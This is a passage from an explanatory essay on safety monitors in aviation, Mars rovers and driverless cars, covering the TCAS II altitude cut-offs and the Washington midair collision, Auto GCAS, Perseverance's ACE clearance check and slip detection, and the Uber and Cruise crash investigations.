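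After version 7.0 of TCAS II entered service in Europe in 2000, monitoring also found many cases in which pilots misunderstood the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", a problem that the equations could not reveal. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, the pilots climbed or descended faster instead of more slowly. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

The assumption that pilots obey TCAS II failed with the worst consequences over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 ft. The controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS II told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS II, but the Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

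The two instructions were compatible and would probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. When one crew did not, the remedy was to reverse both instructions so that the Boeing climbed. Version 7.0 of TCAS II could fail to reverse the instructions when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically, which can happen if one crew follows a controller instead of TCAS II. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1 lists better reversals as one of that version's improvements.

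### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The jet had just turned onto its final approach to runway 33, and the helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on a published route. This timeline combines the NTSB's final report with testimony by its chairwoman, Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

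| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 min | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. They report it in sight and receive permission to avoid it visually. |
| About 20 s | With a conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asks whether the helicopter crew can see the jet. |
| 19 s | TCAS II on the jet announces "Traffic, traffic". |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. A microphone keyed in the helicopter blocks most of the message. |
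| 6 s | The helicopter's instructor asks the pilot to move left. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at about 278 ft. |

TCAS II detected the helicopter and issued the traffic advisory on time. It did not issue an instruction to climb, because it suppresses all resolution advisories below 900 ft above the ground when an aircraft is descending (1,100 ft when climbing). The jet's airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and the announcement did not include the helicopter's position. To find it, the crew had to look at a display and then search outside, during the busiest part of the approach. The NTSB considers it unlikely that they had time for a focused search, and probable that they would have followed an instruction if they had received one, which might have prevented the collision.

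Few of the airline's pilots seem to have known the exact height below which TCAS II suppresses its instructions. Investigators asked five of them, and only one gave the right answer.

Several other safeguards failed that night. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that an Army investigation published in October 2026 found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". The helicopter had no TCAS, and its crew probably misidentified or lost sight of the jet. The route left very little room for error, because a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 ft over the eastern shoreline would pass only about 75 ft below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

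### Why the instructions stop at 900 ft

TCAS II originally could not detect whether another aircraft was on the ground, so jets waiting to take off triggered instructions in arriving aircraft. Engineers solved this problem by suppressing instructions at low heights. Many modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS II could filter out much of this traffic, but according to the NTSB, nobody ever adjusted the heights below which instructions are suppressed.

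There are still good reasons to limit alerts near an airport. An instruction to descend is dangerous close to the ground, and an instruction to climb forces the crew to abandon a landing. Aircraft also routinely pass close to each other there. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the height limits on alerts as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts.

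Control towers get too many conflict alerts, and researchers estimate that 81–87% of them are nuisance alerts. The NTSB cites a study of 607 alerts in which controllers at terminal facilities did not respond to 44% of them, and none of those cases led to an operational error. In the half hour before the jet and the helicopter collided, a conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. The alert for those two aircraft sounded the same as one for a harmless crossing, and the controller took about 6 seconds to respond to it.

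The number of false alarms TCAS II would produce without its cut-off depends on how close aircraft must come to trigger an instruction. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 encounters ended in a collision, and pilots who received an instruction in each would soon stop trusting the system. But on the two helicopter routes beside the airport, there were only 348 encounters within 500 ft from January 2018 to February 2025, or 5.6 a month by the NTSB's calculation. A real system's false alarm rate would fall between these two monthly figures, because it has to issue its instruction before the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other.

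Also, some of these alarms would probably have been valid. A jet passing 75 ft directly above a helicopter would be inside the 100 ft vertical limit for a near midair collision, even if both crews had followed their routes exactly. Pilots might have called the alert a nuisance, but it would have revealed a real danger in the route's design.

The cut-off eliminates false instructions below 900 ft, but it also makes TCAS II miss every collision there that calls for an instruction. This is one extreme of the trade-off that Wan and colleagues proved for situations a monitor cannot tell apart. With better information, such as whether an aircraft is on the ground, a monitor can reduce both kinds of error. Designers who switch off a monitor where its model is unreliable therefore need to check regularly whether the original reason still applies, because people are unlikely to complain about alerts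 they never receive.

### Close calls before the collision

Ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Such records can show where conflicts are frequent and whether they are becoming more common. They can also show how pilots respond to the advisories, as monitoring of version 7.0 did.

Records of resolution advisories, the instructions TCAS II gives pilots, leave out encounters in which the system could not issue one. A jet within 500 ft of a helicopter flying at 200 ft is no higher than 700 ft. This is below both altitude cut-offs for advisories, so none is recorded however close the two aircraft get. Someone who used these records to decide whether the cut-offs were safe would find no evidence against them.

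Radar recordings, which don't depend on alerts, contained the warning signs. So did pilots' voluntary reports, 85 of which described close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. The FAA had access to both but had not used the radar recordings to track close encounters. Another FAA program automatically flagged 874 potentially risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, and the NTSB found that the reviewers mostly considered whether anyone had broken a rule.

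Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered TCAS alerts in jets, because only the jet's crew receives the instruction when the other aircraft has no TCAS. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had caused such alerts. The NTSB recommends a public database of close encounters, defined by measured distance instead of by alerts or reviewers' judgement.

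### What ACAS X would have changed

ACAS X replaces the fixed rules of TCAS II with a probabilistic model of how an encounter may develop. It can also use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity about once a second. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. The FAA estimates that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% and produces 65% fewer alerts than TCAS II. These figures come from simulations of encounters based on real traffic, since no airline yet uses the system.

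MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the Washington encounter for the NTSB with several systems, running each at least 100 times with different measurement errors. It assumed that pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed every instruction, the first after 5 s and later ones after 3 s.

| System | Instructions on the jet stop below | Change in risk of a near midair collision |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 900 ft | baseline |
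| TCAS II, lower cut-off | 300 ft | more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa | 900 ft | no instruction, but a traffic advisory 8 s earlier |
| ACAS Xa, lower cut-off | 300 ft | more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II on the jet | 900 ft | more than 50% lower |

For this encounter, the cut-off mattered more than the quality of the model. The old logic with a lower cut-off would have removed most of the risk, while the new logic with the old cut-off would have given the jet's crew no instruction. With the lower cut-off, the new logic would have reduced the remaining risk from as much as 35% to less than 10%. The benefit of ACAS Xr was limited because the draft version stops issuing alerts below 200 ft, near the helicopter's height. The laboratory expects a much larger benefit if that limit drops to 100 ft.

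The simulations covered only one encounter, which had ended in a collision, so they do not show how many unnecessary instructions a 300 ft cut-off would cause on ordinary approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether lower cut-offs are feasible, and to require them only if the study finds they are safe.

Investigators also simulated a cockpit display that receives ADS-B broadcasts. It would have alerted the jet's crew 59 s before the collision, 40 s earlier than TCAS II did, with the words "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar. Such displays give pilots information without telling them what to do. The Army crew had tablets that could have shown a similar warning 48 s before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio, and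 they were probably too busy flying to look down.

### Why ACAS Xa was not in service

Engineers completed the technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2018. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added the system to international rules from November 2022, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025. Boeing and Airbus would not install it before then because they could not certify it for flights in Europe. When the NTSB published its report in early 2026, there was no ACAS Xa hardware for the type of jet that crashed near Washington, and no rule required airlines to switch. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones. The jet that crashed still had TCAS version 7.0, although the NTSB found that the differences between versions 7.0 and 7.1 did not matter in this encounter.

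The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new airliners and in place of TCAS on existing ones. It also repeated its call for ADS-B receivers, which the FAA had declined to require as recently as November 2024. In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on these receivers (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*).

Congress has moved further on receivers than on the cut-off heights. Under an early House bill, the ALERT Act, the FAA would study lower heights and pass the results to a committee that would advise on new rules. The NTSB objected that this did not fully carry out its recommendation. By mid-November, House and Senate negotiators had agreed on receivers for civilian aircraft but not on the military provisions, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026). Days later, Senator Jerry Moran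 said the debate could continue into 2027, according to *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026).

Negotiators announced a final text on 7 December 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it requires ADS-B receivers and ends the exemption that let military aircraft make routine flights without broadcasting their position. Congress still has to pass it. A receiver could give crews the earlier warning that the jet's pilots lacked, but TCAS II would still stop giving instructions below the same height.

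## Coarse physics in service on fighter aircraft and Mars rovers

TCAS II gives pilots no instructions close to the ground, where the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) mostly operates. Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. On Mars, NASA's Perseverance rover uses Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) to check whether it can cross rough ground. The designers of these systems deliberately used simple physics, and both monitors have a good service record.

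### Pulling up at the last moment

Auto GCAS guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the pilot is the untrusted controller and an automatic pull-up is the fallback.

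1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its velocity and a model of how it responds to the controls.
3. It continuously compares this path with a terrain profile drawn from the map.
4. At the instant the two touch, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the recovery begins. The system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.

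A rough calculation shows how late this can be. Suppose an F-16 is descending at 30° and 250 m/s and needs one second to roll upright. It sinks 125 m during the roll. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull-up, so the aircraft then follows a curve of radius

v²/(4g) ≈ 1,590 m

and loses another 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m before it is level. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 340 m above flat ground, plus a margin. A pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning would use up another 250 m, so a warning would have to sound at about 590 m. Fighter pilots often fly that low on purpose, and many of the warnings would be false alarms.

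The designers' priorities were to prevent crashes and to avoid interfering with normal missions. In 1998, engineers tested an early version for both in more than 350 manoeuvres, including dives at mountainsides. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* explains that waiting until the last moment to intervene avoids false alarms but leaves too little time for a human to recover an F-16. The engineers therefore had to persuade pilots to give up control, usually for a second or less. Pilots accepted the argument that anyone so close to a crash had already misunderstood the situation.

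Pilots can still switch the system off or help it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered at 1,680 ft above the ground, whereas the system alone would have recovered at about 380 ft.

### Saves and gaps

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (some F-16s carry two pilots). These saves are better evidence that a monitor prevented a crash than a TCAS instruction after which two aircraft pass safely, because Auto GCAS acts only when there is almost no time left. Edwards Air Force Base reports that in one case a student pilot had lost consciousness under high g-forces and could not have pulled up himself.

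The count covers only successes, so to estimate how often the system misses a danger, analysts would also need to count the equipped F-16s that hit the ground anyway. Air Combat Command says the system pulled up 1,670 times in development tests without a failure. If those tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.18% (at 95% confidence). Test pilots also may not have flown the situations where the system is weakest.

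The system relies on a stored map, so if a mast, a cable or a new building is missing from the map, the predicted path can pass through that obstacle without triggering a recovery. The early version that Lopez describes carried a radar altimeter, but used it to help locate the aircraft on the map. The pilot also chose a minimum height above the terrain, which allows for small errors in the map or the prediction but not for a tall mast. The map doesn't show other aircraft either, and AFRL has worked on a separate system that protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft.

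### How ACE finds the worst case

To predict whether a rock will hit a rover's underside, software must first calculate how the rover will sit on the ground. Perseverance has three wheels on each side, joined by pivoting arms, so raising one wheel shifts the others and tilts the body. Engineers usually calculate this position by repeatedly improving a guess. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, considered this impractical on the rover's slow, radiation-resistant processor.

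Earlier Mars rovers used a program called GESTALT, which treats the rover as a point and enlarges every obstacle by the rover's radius. This is safe, but it rules out driving over a rock that would fit easily between the wheels. Jezero Crater, where Perseverance landed, has more rocks than any earlier rover's landing site.

ACE instead calculates limits on the rover's position:

1. For each position along a possible path, it draws a box around every place where each wheel might touch the ground.
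2. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. It works out the most extreme suspension angles, tilt and body height that these wheel heights allow. Raising a wheel always moves the relevant joint in the same direction, so it needs to try only the extremes. For three wheels, that means eight combinations.
4. It rejects the position if the worst case breaks a limit on belly clearance, tilt, suspension angle or the uncertainty in wheel height.

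Suppose a rover's belly is 60 cm above the ground when the rover stands on a flat surface. Each wheel may rest from 10 cm below the average ground level to 5 cm above it, and a rock 30 cm high lies between the wheels. If all the wheels are at their lowest, the belly is 50 cm above the average ground level and clears the rock by 20 cm.

ACE also allows for sideways tilt. If the joints on the two sides are 1.2 m apart and their heights can differ by 15 cm, the greatest tilt is arcsin(0.15/1.2), or about 7°. On a belly 1 m wide, that lowers one edge by about 6 cm. After a small correction for the tilt, ACE's clearance limit is about 13 cm (ignoring forward tilt).

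The real rover could not come that close to the rock, because its body is lowest when both sides are down and most tilted when one side is up. ACE combines the lowest height with the greatest tilt because this is quick and can only make the estimate more cautious. If the required clearance were 15 cm, ACE would raise a false alarm here.

Otsu and colleagues compared three planners on simulated terrain, with 20 layouts for each rock density. The planners differed only in how they checked for collisions, and the third used the rover's exact position.

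| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT-style: reached goal | ACE: reached goal | ACE: extra distance | Exact: extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | at least 95% | almost none | almost none |
| 15% | 0% | at least 95% | 12% | almost none |
| 20% | 0% | much less often | 33% | 3% |

The exact planner always reached the goal. ACE was much less cautious than the older method, but its remaining caution mattered on the rockiest ground.

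### The time saved and the price of noisy images

One ACE check takes 10–15 ms on the rover's processor. Otsu and colleagues timed ACE on a test rover's computer and found it two to six times as fast as fitting a flat plane to the ground, which is GESTALT's method. They did not time it against the full suspension calculation. That calculation takes longer on complicated ground, while ACE takes the same time on any terrain.

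According to *Evolution of Mars Rover Surface Navigation Autonomy* (Maimone, 2021), Perseverance plans the next 6 m of its path and runs ACE every 25 cm. The 24 checks for a 6 m path take about a third of a second, while driving it takes more than two minutes. The rover can therefore check many alternative paths while it moves.

In simulations with perfect terrain data, the rover's true position was always within ACE's limits. When a real test rover drove 130 m using its cameras, all the measured quantities were within the limits in 98.74% of samples. Inaccuracies in the height map caused the largest errors, about 3° of tilt and 12 mm of clearance. The supposedly guaranteed limits held in every sample only after engineers widened the range of possible wheel heights by 15 mm in each direction, a margin they had to find by experiment.

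### Distance driven with ACE

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had driven 45.22 km by then, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

The rover depended on ACE for less of its driving than the 90%-plus that NASA often describes as autonomous. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts as autonomous the drives in which the rover mapped the terrain and then followed its instructions regardless of the map, which made up 15% of the distance. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 December 2025 the rover had driven 31.9 km, or 75% of its total, in the mode that chooses a path around hazards. The 2026 paper uses commanded distance, which is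 slightly more than the odometer shows.

Human planners also route the rover around the worst ground, so the distance is not a test of ACE alone. The navigation software has sometimes been too cautious. For two months in 2024, it found no acceptable path across an area of dense rocks and steep slopes, and people had to guide the rover through.

One reason was a tilt limit of 16°. Engineers had based it on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand dunes, so limiting tilt also indirectly protected the rover against poor grip. The limit had caused little trouble on the crater floor. Engineers later raised it, after simulations indicated that this would not harm overall performance, and the rover began to climb slopes of more than 20° autonomously. On those slopes, it depended more on detecting lost grip as it happened.

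### Why ACE does not see loose sand

When ACE can't determine whether a wheel will climb onto a rock, it uses the worse case. It makes no allowance for ground that gives way, because its model includes the shape of the surface but not its strength. Otsu and colleagues acknowledge that designers may need to add wheel slip and sinking, depending on the terrain.

Loose sand is especially deceptive because it is often smooth. On smooth ground, the highest and lowest points under each wheel are close together, so ACE's limits are narrow and the ground appears easy to cross. A more exact suspension model would not reveal the danger.

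The Spirit rover met this danger in 2009, when it drove into a sand trap from which it never escaped, as recalled in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. GESTALT, its terrain check, scored slopes, steps and roughness, none of which shows whether sand will support a wheel. Spirit's twin, Opportunity, had already had a narrow escape. Maimone describes a drive in which its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 m but moved it only 2 m. Slip is the share of the intended distance that is lost, here

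1 − 2/50 = 96%.

The rover's wheels were buried, and the team needed five weeks to free it. On a later drive, Opportunity was checking its progress with its cameras and stopped after 5 m of wheel motion, when slip reached 44%. Recovery took a day.

People can misjudge sand too. In September 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a 15–20° slope that looked like ground the rover had crossed before. The surface was so loose that the rover's drives repeatedly stopped early. They got the rover to the top by heading for a part of the hill where rocks showed through, sometimes driving backwards or across the slope. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% and the science team gave up on reaching the bedrock it wanted to study.

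Rocks can also have hidden properties. Verma and colleagues concluded that two steering faults occurred when wheels pushed against rocks that were mostly buried. The visible part of each rock was small, but the ground held the rest firmly in place.

### How Perseverance watches for slip

Perseverance now measures slip with visual odometry, which compares successive camera images to calculate how far the rover has moved. If it has moved much less than the turning of its wheels would predict, the rover stops. It has used this method for more than 99% of its driving, and the team can set different slip limits for difficult slopes.

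Like the model monitors of Mitsch and Platzer, this check reacts only after reality has stopped matching the model. That is too late for a car on ice, but the rover moves at about 4 cm/s and can stop almost at once, usually before its wheels have dug in far.

Visual odometry needs visible features to track. Kilic, Gu and Gross (2022), in *Proprioceptive Slip Detection for Planetary Rovers in Perceptually Degraded Extraterrestrial Environments*, therefore propose detecting slip with the rover's internal motion sensors instead. On Perseverance, visual odometry succeeded in 99.83% of attempts over the whole mission, but 34 of its failures, 42% of the total, happened on one featureless 75 m stretch in late 2024. If the rover took measurements there at the mission's average rate, about one every 0.9 m, then about 40% of the attempts on that stretch failed.

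The failed measurements stopped the rover on two drives. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They relied on a design specification that the rover can free itself even after 20 m of wheel motion without progress. They could relax the monitor safely because earlier drives had provided evidence about the hidden variable: the ground there was firm. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 m and then recovered.

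### Simulation checks of the AI-planned drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes the method in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and chose waypoints for the rover. It also wrote the drive commands, and it critiqued and revised its own route.

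Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The team uses the same simulation for its daily plans.

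Neither organisation mentions wheel slip in its description of the check. A large number of variables would not show that the check predicts slip correctly, because a simulation can track half a million quantities and still have the wrong value for the strength of the sand. Like a dry run of a computer command, the check is a preview that can differ from what actually happens.

The human drivers who reviewed the route had ground-level images that Claude had not seen. These gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. Their other changes were minor.

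The rover then drove 210 m and 246 m. Its own navigation software still chose the paths between the waypoints, because images from orbit miss many rocks. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes an earlier crossing of a boulder field in which the rover drove 759 m instead of the direct 520 m, largely to avoid rocks that the orbital images had not shown. The December drives therefore tested Claude's route together with the simulation, the human review and the checks on board. With only two drives, both successful, the failure rate could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence).

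### Conditions that other machines may lack

Auto GCAS and ACE have narrow tasks. Auto GCAS has to keep an aircraft above a surface, and ACE has to keep a rover's body off the rocks and within its tilt limits. Engineers know the relevant physics well, because they can measure how an F-16 responds to its controls and how a suspension arm turns. Mountains and rocks stay where they are, so a map loaded before take-off or an image taken minutes earlier is usually still correct. The frozen-environment assumption, which caused so many errors for software agents, therefore does little harm here.

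The fallbacks are also unusually safe. A rover that stops loses some time, and engineers on Earth can study its images before it moves again. A fighter that pulls out of a dive usually has empty air above it. In traffic, by contrast, stopping can itself cause harm.

Even another aircraft may lack a suitable fallback. An aircraft that can pull only 2 g has about 1 g left after gravity, while the F-16 in the earlier example has 4 g left. At the same speed and angle, it would need about four times as much height to pull out of the dive. Its monitor would have to act much earlier, and more of its interventions would be unnecessary. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* (Trombetta, 2016) explored giving heavy aircraft several escape paths instead of one. A heavy aircraft might then turn away from a mountain it could not climb over, but the monitor has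 to predict every path and compare each one with the map.

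## What investigations of driverless-car crashes found

A driverless car can brake, pull over or rely on a person for help, but none of these is as safe as stopping is for a rover on Mars. Investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes down to fractions of a second. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software failed to predict that a pedestrian would enter the car's lane, and the person supervising the car was looking away. In San Francisco in 2023, a car stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath it.

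### Tempe: a walking pedestrian predicted to stay still

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a driverless car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows from the car's data how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

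| Time before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above |
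| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The SUV slowed slightly in the last 1.5 s, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. As the pedestrian's classification kept changing, the software switched between predicting that she would stay still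 and predicting that she would move along the next lane, and neither would have brought her into the SUV's path.

A constant-velocity model would probably have done better, because the sensors had followed the pedestrian across the road, and extending her path in a straight line would have put her in the SUV's lane. As in the maze experiment where the encoder discarded the block, the software lost information that the sensors had captured.

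Classifying her correctly would have helped only if the software had done so consistently. The software never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only after it had classified them as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

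### The second without braking

The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the designers had not allowed hard braking just to soften an impact.

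The two limits determine how early the software had to recognise the danger. If the braking builds up at a rate j to a maximum a, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

d = vT − jT³/6 + (v − jT²/2)²/(2a), where T = a/j.

T is the time the braking takes to reach its maximum. With v = 20 m/s (45 mph), a = 7 m/s² and j = 5 m/s³, T is 1.4 s and

d = 25.7 + 16.3 = 42 m.

The SUV's radar first detected the pedestrian when she was 107 m away. The SUV could have stopped comfortably within its limits if its software had predicted her path at any time up to about two seconds before the impact. The software recognised the emergency when only about 22 m remained.

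By then, braking without the delay but within the same limits would only have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 30 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the impact speed below 25 mph. A slower car would also have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

### The operator and the disabled Volvo brakes

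The system relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software gave no alert when it began to withhold braking, and alerted the operator only 0.2 s before the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, until about a second before the impact.

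The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because of distraction by the phone, as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.
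- The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Uber originally put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it switched to one, who had to both watch the road and record unusual events. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic brakes, a simpler monitor that could have acted independently of Uber's software. Uber had them switched off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

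Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car's automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The SUV was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. In a track test in Britain, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it, which gave some support to the simulations.

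When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. Uber's own software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, accounted for the possibility of jaywalking, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

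### San Francisco: a correct prediction for each road user alone

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had crossed against the signal, and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Times in this table count from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

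| Time | Speed of Cruise car | Event | Software's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | Neither will enter the car's path |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane | Tracks the pedestrian only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The car begins to brake and steer right | Something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The car hits the pedestrian | Side impact |
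| 1.78 s | 0 mph | The car stops | Not yet in an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 s | Starts moving | The car pulls forward with the pedestrian underneath | Must pull over |
| 5.8 s | Moving | One rear wheel has turned out of step with the others | Malfunction; must stop immediately |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | The car stops for good | – |

The driverless car's software accurately tracked the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the car's own. It did not consider that a collision between the woman and the Nissan could push one of them into the car's lane.

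Exponent called this lack of anticipation a contributing factor, but found that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 s before contact, when she had only just landed in its lane. A typical human driver needs at least 1.1 s to react even to an expected hazard, so a careful person would probably have hit her too.

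### When pulling over is unsafe

After the impact, the Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 ft at up to 7.7 mph. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car chose its response from the kind of road user involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases it pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. In this crash, two errors led it to pull over:

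1. To locate the impact, the software used the position it had tracked for the object just before contact. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could then see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and so recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
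2. After a side impact, the car had to stop in the outermost lane. It was already there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept its position.

The collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so misclassification was not a factor here. The car also had the necessary information, because one of its side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

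The Simplex architecture relies on a fallback that is safe to start from the system's actual state. Pulling over is safe if nobody is in front of the car or underneath it, which the software wrongly determined to be the case. Simulating the manoeuvre first, as the Black-Box Simplex architecture does, would not have helped if the simulation had used the same wrong position for the pedestrian.

A check on the car's own movement finally stopped it. The pedestrian's body resisted the motion, and one rear wheel turned a different distance from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and triggered an immediate stop about four seconds after the car had started moving again.

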